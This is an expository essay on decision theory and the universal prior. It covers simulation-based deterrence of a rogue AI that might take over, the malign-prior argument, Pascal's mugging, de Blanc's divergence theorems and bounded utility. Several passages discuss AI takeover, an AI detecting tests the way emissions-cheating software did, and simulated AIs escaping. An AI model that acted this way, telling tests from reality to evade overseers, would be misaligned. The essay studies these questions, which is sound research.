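Dai had given up UDASSA by the time Nelson cited it. *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007) describes a mad scientist who has uploaded you into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it shows 0, he makes 90 more copies of you, all of which will give the same answer. He then asks you to guess whether the die shows 0, and will support your family if you are right. If you count copies, the probability of a 0 is 91/(91 + 9), or 91 per cent. Dai would still guess "not 0", because that supports his family in nine outcomes out of ten, and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

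A reader of Dai's post pointed out that the copies would matter if you wanted a reward for yourself. They would matter to AIXI-tl, which values only the reward in its own input. An AI that cares about the world outside its computer is more like the parent in Dai's example, so adding simulations might change its beliefs about where it is without changing what it does.

### Dr. Evil and the brain race

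The philosopher Adam Elga had already proposed deterring a human villain by duplicating him. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message that it has made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

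Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender. To show this, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The man who wakes up doesn't know whether he is Al or the duplicate, or whether the coin landed heads or tails.

The duplication doesn't depend on the coin, so learning "I am Al" should leave the probability of heads at 10 per cent. This makes "heads, and I am Al" one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". Elga then supposes that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes remembers being Al, so the memory is no evidence about the coin, and heads should stay at 10 per cent. So "heads, and I am Al" is also one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails cases must therefore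 be equally likely, at 45 per cent each, and the heads cases have 5 per cent each.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who knows a coin is fair faces a risk with known odds, but someone who has no idea who he is may have no odds to work with. Other critics call the argument circular because they think the step in which only one man wakes assumes the conclusion.

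Even if Elga is right, his principle doesn't cover Nelson's case, because it applies only to individuals who exist in the same possible world. Elga thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to being yourself and being a deceived brain in some other possible world. Dr. Evil and his duplicate exist in the same world, but the simulated AIXI-tl exists only if Alice won, and the real one only if Bob won. Nelson therefore has to get his odds from the coin and the program lengths.

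Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and facing torture if it surrendered. The philosophers could reply with thousands, and he with millions. Nelson guessed in *Adam Elga on deterrence* that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place, but admitted that nobody could test the guess.

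Nelson had thought of a similar race for AIs. If Bob wins, the rogue could create many simulated copies of itself and reward them all. If there are 1,000 equally easy-to-find instances of the rogue in Bob's world and one in Alice's, the probability that Alice won is 1/1,001, just below the 0.001 required for her promise to work.

However, the rogue may not follow through, because once it learns that it is the original, it has no interest in rewarding copies. Nelson thought it might put the copies somewhere hard to reach, such as deep underground or in outer space, so that it would not be tempted to take back their resources. He later withdrew this draft because he decided that AIXI doesn't reason about copies in this way, but he still listed it as a problem for AIs that use something like evidential decision theory.

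### Nelson's own doubts

Nelson called the idea a possible last line of defence, with a small but not negligible chance of working. He worried from the start that it would work only if AIXI-tl could calculate what Alice's AI will do, because AIXI-tl treats any future it can't compute as zero reward forever. If Alice's AI is likely to build a successor too complex for AIXI-tl to follow, both entries in the simulation column of the table become 0, and AIXI-tl takes over because 1 is more than 0.999.

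This depends oddly on the range the designers choose for rewards. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, a future worth 0 would be the best possible, and by Nelson's reasoning AIXI-tl would seek out worlds it couldn't compute.

In December 2007 he listed other ways the deterrent could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its programmers, sure that their own world was real, might have built that belief into it as an axiom. If it had evolved, it might have learned to act as though its world was real because doing so was useful. Or its goals might explicitly concern things outside any simulation, or rule out giving in to manipulation even when giving in would benefit it.

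*Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (Nelson, 2012) gives a longer list of problems. Survivors might not bother to run the simulations, or might think it unethical to create minds for this purpose. A simulated rogue might escape. Other simulators, with other demands, might matter more to the AI than Alice does. Nelson also wrote that AIXI-tl can't act sensibly once it knows of computers as powerful as itself. This seriously undermines his 2007 example, because Alice's AI needs such a computer to run AIXI-tl.

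Nelson's "Open Promise" was a partial answer to the problem of not knowing which promise would work. People would commit now to ask a future Friendly AI which promise they should have made, and then keep that one. Keeping it could use no more than about 0.00001 of their future resources, and Nelson wanted a gain on the scale of reducing the chance of humanity's destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent.

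### Can the AI refuse to listen?

In a Less Wrong discussion of the proposal, one reader argued that the AI could commit itself first. Before looking at the outside world, it could rewrite itself so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would see the rewrite and realise that threatening it was useless.

This works only if the simulators give up. Suppose they punish an AI that has made itself deaf just as they punish one that listened and refused. Another reader compared the two choices. Let Pb be the AI's chance of reaching its goal if it takes over the real world, Pg its chance if it spares people, and Pn the probability that it is not in a simulation. A deaf AI succeeds with probability Pb × Pn, so deafness pays only if

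Pb × Pn > Pg.

With Nelson's payoffs, 1 − p must therefore be above 0.999, the same condition as before. Deafness gains the AI nothing against simulators who keep their word. But simulators who expect every AI to be deaf have no reason to run simulations, so much depends on whether they would still run them.

The AI might also recognise the simulation. One sceptic cited car makers whose engine software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A learning system could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Defenders replied that a mind that has always lived in a simulation has nothing to compare it with, so it doesn't know how detailed reality should be. Such a mind might still notice small inconsistencies, or study the simulation's laws of physics and find that they rule out simulations on that scale.

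Another objection is that the chance of being simulated may not deter an AI that wants real paperclips. It may conclude that it should take over if its world is real, and that nothing it does matters if its world is simulated. The objection doesn't apply to Nelson's calculating AI, because a sum done inside a simulation is still done, or to AIXI-tl, because reward reaches its input in both worlds. To deter the paperclip AI, the simulators would have to reward it with real paperclips outside the simulation.

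There are also a great many possible AIs to simulate. The rogue might want digits of pi, very large prime numbers, or some obscure constant. Defenders said that the Friendly AI need only simulate a random sample, so that any rogue would think it might be in the sample. But if there are a billion equally likely kinds and the Friendly AI runs a million simulations, a particular kind has only about one chance in a thousand of being included. In 2024, the main question became whether the rogue should care about that chance.

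### From deterrence to trade

Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, used it to recast Nelson's threat as a trade. Whatever decided which AI people built takes the place of the coin toss. In worlds where the unfriendly AI came first, it gives up a small part of its world to human values, because the Friendly AI would have given up part of its own world to the unfriendly AI's goals if it had come first. The Friendly AI keeps its side of the trade for the same reason.

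Each agent can be sure its world is real, but it has to either care about worlds that it knows did not happen or choose its policy as though it did not yet know which world it was in. AIXI does neither, but an updateless agent of the kind Dai proposed might.

Nesov concluded that an unfriendly AI is better than no AI, because it can at least trade with the Friendly AIs of other possible worlds. Someone then suggested keeping an unfriendly AI ready to launch in case some other disaster was about to end civilisation. Nesov later said he was much less certain and didn't see how anyone could use the idea in practice.

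### The 2024 dispute

The argument returned in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). It answered a post by Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not save people from a hostile superintelligence. (It was partly a message to the AI itself, which Matolcsi expected to read it. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, had also addressed future AIs directly and discussed Nelson's idea.)

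Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. The AI passes this test if it changes its own code so that it will never harm the people on its Earth, before it becomes clever enough to investigate whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that fails gets at best a server to run on.

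This deal gives the paperclip AI real matter. If its world is real, it gives up one planet by sparing the Earth, and if its world is simulated, it gains ten. An AI that values planets equally should accept if the probability q of being simulated satisfies 10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11, which is about 9 per cent. That is far more than the 0.1 per cent in Nelson's example, where AIXI-tl gave up almost nothing by sparing people. The simulators can lower the threshold by offering more of their own matter.

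Soares doubted that the winners would have enough resources to do this. He argued that humanity's fate may already be almost settled, so that very few branches of the quantum multiverse that start from today's world end differently. If survival would take 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors have about 2^(-75) of the total weight, and everything they own wouldn't be enough to secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi answered that the simulators could come from a world that split off 200 years ago, when much more was still undecided, rather than from one that split off today.

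Soares and Matolcsi also disagreed about whether the winners would want to give up planets to save an Earth. Soares thought they might have better uses for the planets. Matolcsi replied that many people would give up a few, and that he planned to do so himself.

### The 2^(-N) objection

The technical dispute was about what probability the AI should give to being simulated. In Soares's version, if the AI gives probability p to being in an ordinary branch of physics, it should give about p × 2^(-N) to being in a simulation, where N is the simulators' uncertainty, in bits, about which AIs arise in the real world. If the simulators have 2^100 equally plausible candidates and can run 2^20 simulations, any particular candidate has a 1 in 2^80 chance of being simulated.

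Matolcsi thought that Soares had counted the improbability of the AI's particular details only against the hypothesis that it is simulated. The AI doesn't know which AIs physics produces either, so its details are just as surprising if its world is real. He imagined that half of all civilisations avoid an AI takeover, and that each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, and an AI that knows only this should put the probability of being simulated at two thirds. Learning that gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, or that its makers have two eyes, shouldn't change that probability if the AI can't tell whether such facts are more likely in a real world or a simulated one.

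In reply, Soares compares history to a gas that started out squeezed into one corner of a box and then spread. It is easy to invent plausible arrangements of the particles now, but almost none of them would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Simulators can invent plausible worlds just as easily, but almost none of them would be worlds that physics really produces.

An example with smaller numbers suggests that the answer depends on what the AI can calculate. Suppose physics produces 1,000 kinds of AI, but the simulators can't distinguish these from 999,000 equally plausible others, so they simulate all million kinds equally often. An AI that could work out the list of 1,000 and find itself on it should cut its odds of being simulated by a factor of 1,000, because only one simulated AI in 1,000 would be on the list. An AI that can't work out the list has no reason to change its odds.

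Soares seems to be right about an ideal Solomonoff predictor, which has unlimited computing power and could make that calculation. Matolcsi seems to be right about a young AI, which can't yet make it, and he insists that the AI commit itself early, before it can. Soares admitted that his argument contained a "wobbly step" and that nobody yet has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason about such things. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, and Soares was willing if they could agree on the terms.

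Soares also raised an objection that doesn't depend on N: an AI that cares about the outside world may not care how many of its copies are in simulations. This is Dai's point about the die, and it means that "I should behave" may not follow from "I am probably simulated". Rewarding the AI with real planets helps, because its choice in a simulation then affects the world outside. An AI might also treat the offer as a threat and have a policy of ignoring threats, though Matolcsi denied that ten free planets and a comfortable retirement amounted to a threat.

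### Who else might be simulating?

If an AI can be influenced by the possibility that Alice is simulating it, it can also be influenced by the possibility that someone else is. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this might be a general defect of the universal prior. Dai's prize-winning objection to BoMAI was of the same kind.

Suppose you use the universal prior to predict the signal from a camera, and you base important decisions on the predictions. One program predicts the signal by simulating our universe and finding the camera in it, which takes a lot of bits. Another simulates a very simple universe for an enormous time, until intelligent life takes it over. The inhabitants work out that a short program might be reading bits from some easily described place in their universe, so they simulate worlds like ours and write the camera's signal there. Their program then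 predicts as well as the first one and keeps its weight. When you face an important decision, they write something else to push it in a direction they like.

The program only has to specify a universe whose inhabitants will think of the plot. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimated the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules in which complicated patterns can grow. Programmers have written the game in as few as six bytes, which Xu counts as about four bytes of information. He allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for where to read the output. To be safe, he puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes.

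The inhabitants save bits by being selective. Xu guesses that they would care only about the one universe in a million to a billion whose choice of universal machine favours them, and about perhaps one decision in 1,000. Concentrating on these makes each of them 30 to 40 bits more probable. But even Xu's lowest figure of 10 bytes is 80 bits, so on these numbers the honest program would still be far more probable. Xu relies on a further saving from the facts behind an important decision, which he thinks hold at least a megabyte of information, leaving plenty of room for a small alien universe. But much of that megabyte is presumably ordinary history, which both programs have to reproduce.

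In a discussion of Christiano's argument, a sceptic estimated how many bits each step would need. The best guesses came to 96 bits for a civilisation that emerges, finds a channel it can control, sends good predictions and then betrays us, but only 30 for a program that picks out important data streams directly. The 66-bit difference would make the direct program about 10^20 times as probable. The reply was that 30 bits was much too low, because "a data stream that someone is using for predictions worth manipulating" is complicated to specify, though neither side could calculate these lengths.

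Another critic argued that the inhabitants could not find the output. On a machine with a separate output tape, nothing in their world shows what the machine is writing. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally long one writes a 0. The inhabitants know at most that their world has matched somebody's data so far, so their best plan is to carry on as normal. Christiano had expected them to study the simplest ways of reading bits out of their universe and to send messages through many of these at once. This might work on some machines and fail on others.

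Rival civilisations might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu doubts this, because a universe's weight falls so quickly with its complexity that the simplest one whose inhabitants care about a given decision may outweigh the rest. If 100 civilisations were equally placed, each could act with 1 per cent probability, and Xu reckons that each would then get a hundredth of the resources on average.

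### Later replies

The universal prior is uncomputable, so no inhabitant of a program can run it or simulate anyone who does. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asked how such inhabitants could "search" for universes that use it. The argument needs a gap between the power it takes to use the prior and the power it takes to understand it well enough to control it. A reply to the post pointed out that such gaps are common, because several algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency can usually solve the same problem. People also reason about uncomputable things all the time, as Christiano does in his argument.

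In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi argued that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory. If he is right, replacing the prior would not remove the problem, since any reasoner that takes simulations seriously has to ask what the simulators want.

Wyeth was at first sceptical of Christiano's argument because a good prior should track reality, so if we probably are in a simulation, it is correct to expect interference. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that he changed his mind in part because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Its data could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a thinking machine. Simulators care only about decision makers, so a hypothesis that includes simulators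 already contains most of that specification. The predictor therefore gives simulators too much weight because, like AIXI, which could not recognise its copy, it does not take its own physical body into account.

Dai had replied to an earlier version of Wyeth's scepticism by comparing the programs part by part. If the simulators' universe has the same laws of physics as ours, each program needs those laws, some starting conditions and a pointer to a planet, either a real one or a physical replica built by the simulators. Dai saw no reason for the replica's program to be much longer, and the simulators might run a trillion replicas. Even if each replica's program were 30 bits longer, the replicas together would outweigh the original by about 900 to 1.

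Wyeth answers that the program must also specify when the simulators interfere. Fewer than 2^(k+1) moments can have a description of k bits or less, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as history goes on. A predictor that keeps seeing ordinary physics should eventually predict that nobody will interfere. This happens slowly, and its predictions might still allow for interference for many years, especially around important events.

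He adds that the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power to spare, and that its inhabitants must badly want to influence other universes. He compares the argument to "I think, therefore God exists", and he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". LessWrong's list *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, has ten posts on the subject, and Wyeth's is the most recent.

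In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one reader hoped that a better decision theory would help, since simulators would have no reason to simulate an agent that refused to do what they want. Someone answered that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and those beliefs come from the prior. A hostile hypothesis makes the agent's model of the world predict that most of its options will end in disaster, and to the agent this doesn't look like an attack.

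Another reader preferred a predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It has an error bound similar to that of Solomonoff's predictor, but only relative to other predictors within the same limits, and this bound also doesn't restrict when the errors happen. A program with its own goals could predict perfectly for years, then make its one false prediction on the decision that mattered to those goals. The objector said they might pay $400 for an explanation of how the bound rules this out.

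## Do vast payoffs overwhelm a program-length prior?

The simulators in these arguments offered fairly modest rewards, such as ten planets. In October 2007 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a promise or threat were too large for any complexity penalty to offset. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

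The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. A common answer to Pascal is that we can imagine just as many gods who punish belief, and that infinite rewards and punishments are all the same size and so cancel out. The mugger's number is finite, so this answer is much harder to use.

### Large numbers with short names

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

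- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below

The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, is too large for anyone to picture. Even 3^3^3^3, which is far smaller, has about 3.6 trillion digits. But a short program can compute 3^^^^3 given unlimited time.

Suppose the mugger's whole story, including the world outside ours and his reasons for wanting five dollars, takes 1,000 bits to describe. The universal prior gives it a weight of at least 2^(-1000), or about 10^(-301). If he threatened only 3^(3^(3^3)) people, a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, multiplying by that weight would remove about 301 of those digits. Adding a fifth three to the tower would lengthen the description by only a few bits.

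A program-length prior can offset payoffs that are merely large. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue published in 2009, the mugger offers Pascal a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. Yudkowsky later objected that this was too few, since a story that takes more than 60 bits to describe has a probability below one in a quintillion. To overwhelm the prior, the stakes have to grow like an exponential of an exponential. To offset a googolplex of lives, which is 10^(10^100), the story would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

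Many readers replied that the mugger might just as well kill those people if you pay. For this reply to work, the two possibilities would have to cancel almost perfectly. If their probabilities are both around 2^(-1000) and differ by one part in 10^1000, multiplying the number of people by the difference removes only about 1,300 of its 3.6 trillion digits. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI would calculate the two probabilities without trying to make them equal. If paying were slightly more dangerous, the AI would refuse, but for an equally strange reason.

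We therefore can't determine from the prior whether such an AI would pay the mugger. That depends on a tiny difference between two programs that nobody can write down, and choosing a different universal machine could reverse the difference. The problem arises even without a mugger, because the AI can think of these hypotheses by itself.

### De Blanc's theorems

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem in 2006 with the mathematician Peter de Blanc, who later proved that it affects every choice such an agent makes. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent must add up probability times utility over infinitely many hypotheses, and this sum may not converge to a finite value.

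You can write the number n in about 2 log2 n bits, so a hypothesis that promises 2^n units of utility can have a weight of roughly 1/n². Its contribution to the expected-utility sum is then 2^n/n², which grows even as the hypothesis becomes less likely, from about 10 for n = 10 to 2,600 for n = 20 and 1.2 million for n = 30.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a much more general result. The agent chooses an input to an unknown function that takes a natural number and returns another, and it has seen the function's outputs for only finitely many inputs. There are three conditions:

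1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits what it has seen.
2. A program can calculate, for each of these hypotheses, a positive number that is no greater than its probability.
3. The size of the utility of each output is at least as great as the value of some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. If the utility function is computable, expected utility converges for every input only if utility is bounded, meaning it stays between two fixed limits.

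Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the relevant input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. (If some computable function stayed above B, you could write a program that computed that function's value at its own place in the list and printed a larger number.) For each of these programs, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits the data and then returns an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The second condition sets a computable limit on how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink. Infinitely many terms in the sum, each a utility times a probability, therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge in any order.

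Choosing a different universal machine doesn't help, because 2^(-length) is easy to calculate and so any machine satisfies the second condition. Priors that penalize length far more severely also satisfy it.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. Utility here depends on the agent's whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If a program can find, for any level of utility, a possible continuation of the agent's history that guarantees more than that level, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find continuations that guarantee utility below any level, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

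De Blanc writes that an agent like this has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility". If every policy has infinite expected utility, they all tie, and if the values are undefined, the agent can't compare them. In either case, we can't use expected utility to predict what the agent will do.

A real machine would still make a choice, because it would have to stop adding at some point. Suppose the first four hypotheses change the case for paying by +10, −100, +1,000 and −10,000. The running totals are 10, −90, 910 and −9,090. The machine pays if it stops after one or three hypotheses and refuses if it stops after two or four, so its choice depends on how much computing time it has.

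De Blanc listed several possible responses to his theorem. The utility function could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, although expected utility might still diverge. The function could also be uncomputable. For example, an agent could value a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, which has no upper limit but grows slowly enough to keep expected utility finite, at least with the steeply falling prior he gave as an example. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. He thought the simplest remedy was a bounded utility function.

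### Bounded utility

AIXI's utility is bounded because each reward lies within a fixed range and its lifetime is finite. If rewards go up to 1 and AIXI lives for a billion cycles, a hypothesis with a weight of 10^(-301) can change the expected total by at most 10^(-292), which is too little for the mugger's offer to matter. The bound protects AIXI because it is low compared with the improbability of the mugger's story. If AIXI lived for 2^2000 cycles, a 1,000-bit threat could control its decisions.

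Bounding utility also doesn't guarantee that there is a best action. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of the history determines the utility to within any chosen margin. On the space of histories they use, every continuous function is bounded, but not every bounded function is continuous. For example, suppose a button gives an agent utility 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, and the agent gets nothing if it never presses. Waiting one more step always gives slightly more utility, so an agent that always prefers the better plan never presses the button and gets nothing.

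The agent also needs a value for histories that stop, because some programs in the universal prior stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment where the safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending the history each time, and otherwise gives a reward of 2. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If stopping is treated as death, with zero reward afterwards, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

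They suggest that a program's silence could instead mean that the agent doesn't know what comes next. If the agent then assumes the worst reward the environment can give, which is 1, taking the risk is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice. The agent acts differently even though its prior is the same.

Someone who wants to help as many people as possible may not have a bounded utility function, and giving them one changes their choices. Replacing each utility f with f/(f + 1) can reorder gambles, although a commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought this harmless because it keeps every value below 1 and preserves the order of outcomes. Outcomes worth 1 and 9, for example, become worth 0.5 and 0.9. A 20 per cent chance of the better outcome was worth 1.8, more than a certainty of the other, but is now worth 0.18, which is less.

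*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this is part of a wider problem. In its example, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if you accept a 0.1 per cent cut in your chance of getting them, and he keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10^21 of getting anything.

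They prove that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes not worth accepting a slightly smaller chance to get a better good, however much better that good is. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. For an agent that maximises expected value, being timid is equivalent to having an upper limit on value.

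If f in the commenter's formula is the number of years divided by 100, a century is worth 0.5, and the value approaches 1 as the years increase. A timid agent using this formula accepts the devil's first five offers, which bring it to a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. It would refuse the sixth even if the devil offered a googolplex of years.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity can make the best choice depend on remote events that nobody can affect. If the value of happy lives levels off as their number grows, discovering a vast happy population in a distant galaxy could change how much risk we should take to save people here.

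### A penalty for leverage

The prior shouldn't make the mugger's claim less likely merely because the number of victims grows, since a disaster isn't less likely just because it would kill more people. Yudkowsky gave the example of the physicists who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But Hanson, commenting under the 2007 post, suggested that worlds with many victims should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to do. This reason to doubt the mugger doesn't depend on how bad the outcome is.

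If N people exist, they can't all have sole control over whether the others live. If only one does, and you know only that you are one of the N, your chance of being that person is 1/N. Multiplying by N lives gives an expected value of one life, however large N is. Yudkowsky replied "Aha!" He called this a "leverage penalty" in *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

It isn't enough on its own. If every possible N contributes one life, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with the usual penalty for complexity. If the claim about N people has a probability of 2^(-K(N))/N, the expected number of lives is

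Σ 2^(-K(N))/N × N = Σ 2^(-K(N)) ≤ 1.

The total is now finite, but the agent may be unable to believe the truth. Yudkowsky imagined a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, so what we do now could affect all of them. The leverage penalty gives this a prior probability of about one in a googolplex. Overcoming that takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, and a century of eyesight at a million bits per second provides about 3 × 10^15. In his story, a colleague of hers concludes that the equations must be wrong.

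The penalty does not cause this difficulty in the universe as we know it. Yudkowsky supposed that the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived might decide the fate of 10^80 future centuries of life. He put the prior probability of being in that position at about 10^(-68), and 226 bits of evidence are enough to offset that.

He also noticed that an agent with the penalty might still pay the mugger. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. His claim then has a probability of 10^9/N, and paying him saves a billion lives on average. The agent would hand over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that he was lying. Yudkowsky found this odd. He said he would question his prior if the sky really opened, but not if someone merely asked him to imagine it, and admitted that this was logically incoherent.

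Dominance, the property behind the universal prior's prediction guarantee, requires every hypothesis to have at least a minimum weight that depends only on its program's length. De Blanc's theorem shows that these minimum weights are enough to make the expected-utility sum diverge for the unbounded utilities he considered. Any prior that makes the sum converge must push the weights of some hypotheses below every limit that a program can calculate, so it gives up dominance. For the dark energy equations, the leverage penalty weakens the prediction guarantee by as much as 3.3 × 10^100 bits.

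It is also unclear who counts toward the penalty. A commenter replaced the people with an even larger number of pigs on a factory farm. The agent knows it isn't a pig, so adding pigs doesn't obviously make its own position less likely. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested counting every cause and effect in the world instead of every person. This would cover the pigs, but the agent would have to treat its own position as a random draw from all events, which is a strong assumption for a prior.

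Dai proposed putting the penalty into the agent's values. As in UDASSA, a person's weight would fall as the number of bits needed to locate them rose, so all the people in a universe together could never count for more than the universe itself. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him and made him easier to find. Dai answered that it would, and so would the lives of everyone near him. Dai was sceptical of his own proposal too, but insisted that some discount was needed for the sum to converge.

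### Charging for running time

A program can print the expression 3^^^^3 quickly, but simulating that many people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that takes running time into account. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) study a version in which a program of length ℓ that needs t steps to print the data has a weight of 2^(-ℓ)/t. They prove that the data no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. If each of the mugger's victims takes at least one step to simulate, and the program has to simulate them to produce what the agent sees, the penalty for running time cancels the number of victims.

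Yudkowsky called this "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether it was true. It would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation. Filan and colleagues prove good prediction bounds for their prior, but only when a program can calculate the true probabilities, to within a constant factor, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. If our universe takes longer than that to compute, the bounds don't apply.

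The penalty for running time also fails when a large payoff takes little computation to produce. If an agent's utility is a number it reads on a screen, a program can print a 1 followed by a million zeros in about a million steps. The penalty removes about six of those zeros.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Most people would laugh at the mugger and keep their money. A designer could copy this by making an AI ignore any possibility whose probability is below, say, 10^(-20). The AI couldn't apply this rule to the prior, because every hypothesis longer than about 67 bits, probably including the true one, starts below the limit. It would have to wait until evidence had raised the probability of some hypotheses.

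Even then, the result depends on how the AI divides up the possibilities. Each exact sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^(-30), so an AI that considered them one at a time would ignore every sequence. If it grouped them by the number of heads, it would ignore only the most lopsided results. It might also dismiss a million separate dangers that were each just below the limit, although their combined probability could be almost a million times the limit.

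The rule is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. When the devil's next offer would lower the probability from just above the limit to just below it, no number of extra years can make up for the drop.

Some philosophers would rather accept recklessness, which they often call fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting it has implausible consequences even for people who don't maximise expected value. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, he also distrusts our intuitions about these cases because people often treat low probabilities as zero. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position, in which rationality rules out the most sweeping forms of both views but permits a range of attitudes between them. If he is right, two fully rational agents who share the same prior and care about the same things could disagree about whether to take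 a long shot.

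## Can the universal prior handle a world that no program computes?

Every hypothesis in the universal prior is a program, so the prior has no correct description of a world whose physics does something no program can do. The mugger's 3^^^^3 doesn't raise this problem, because a short program can compute it given unlimited time. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, turned the problem into a story for the everything-list.

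### The aliens' box

In the story, an advanced civilisation tells Earth that some laws of physics are not computable. It offers to sell halting oracles, sealed black boxes that answer one question an hour about whether a given program will ever stop. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no evidence that it is a fake, so people get ready to buy boxes for their families. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior (as part of UDASSA) and gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

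Most people would start to believe in the box after enough tests. Dai concluded from this that the universal prior leaves out part of what we ordinarily mean by learning from experience.

Goertzel replied to Dai that a finite mind can't distinguish something uncomputable from something merely beyond its own resources, so a theory of learning shouldn't give them different probabilities. His colleague Moshe Looks pointed out that the AI could give some probability to a box that solves the halting problem for programs up to some size S. The answers for those programs make a finite list, and a program can contain any finite list. Looks said this would be his own best guess about the box.

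Dai agreed, but calculated that the AI would give such a box a probability of only about 2^(-S). His reason was that the first S bits of Chaitin's number, the halting probability, are enough to work out which programs of up to S bits halt. For example, if the number begins 0.101 in binary, it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. One can run all programs side by side and, whenever one of length ℓ halts, add 2^(-ℓ) to a running total. The total eventually passes 0.625. If a program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 0.125 and push the total above 0.75, which is more than Chaitin's number. So any program of that length still running at that point will never halt.

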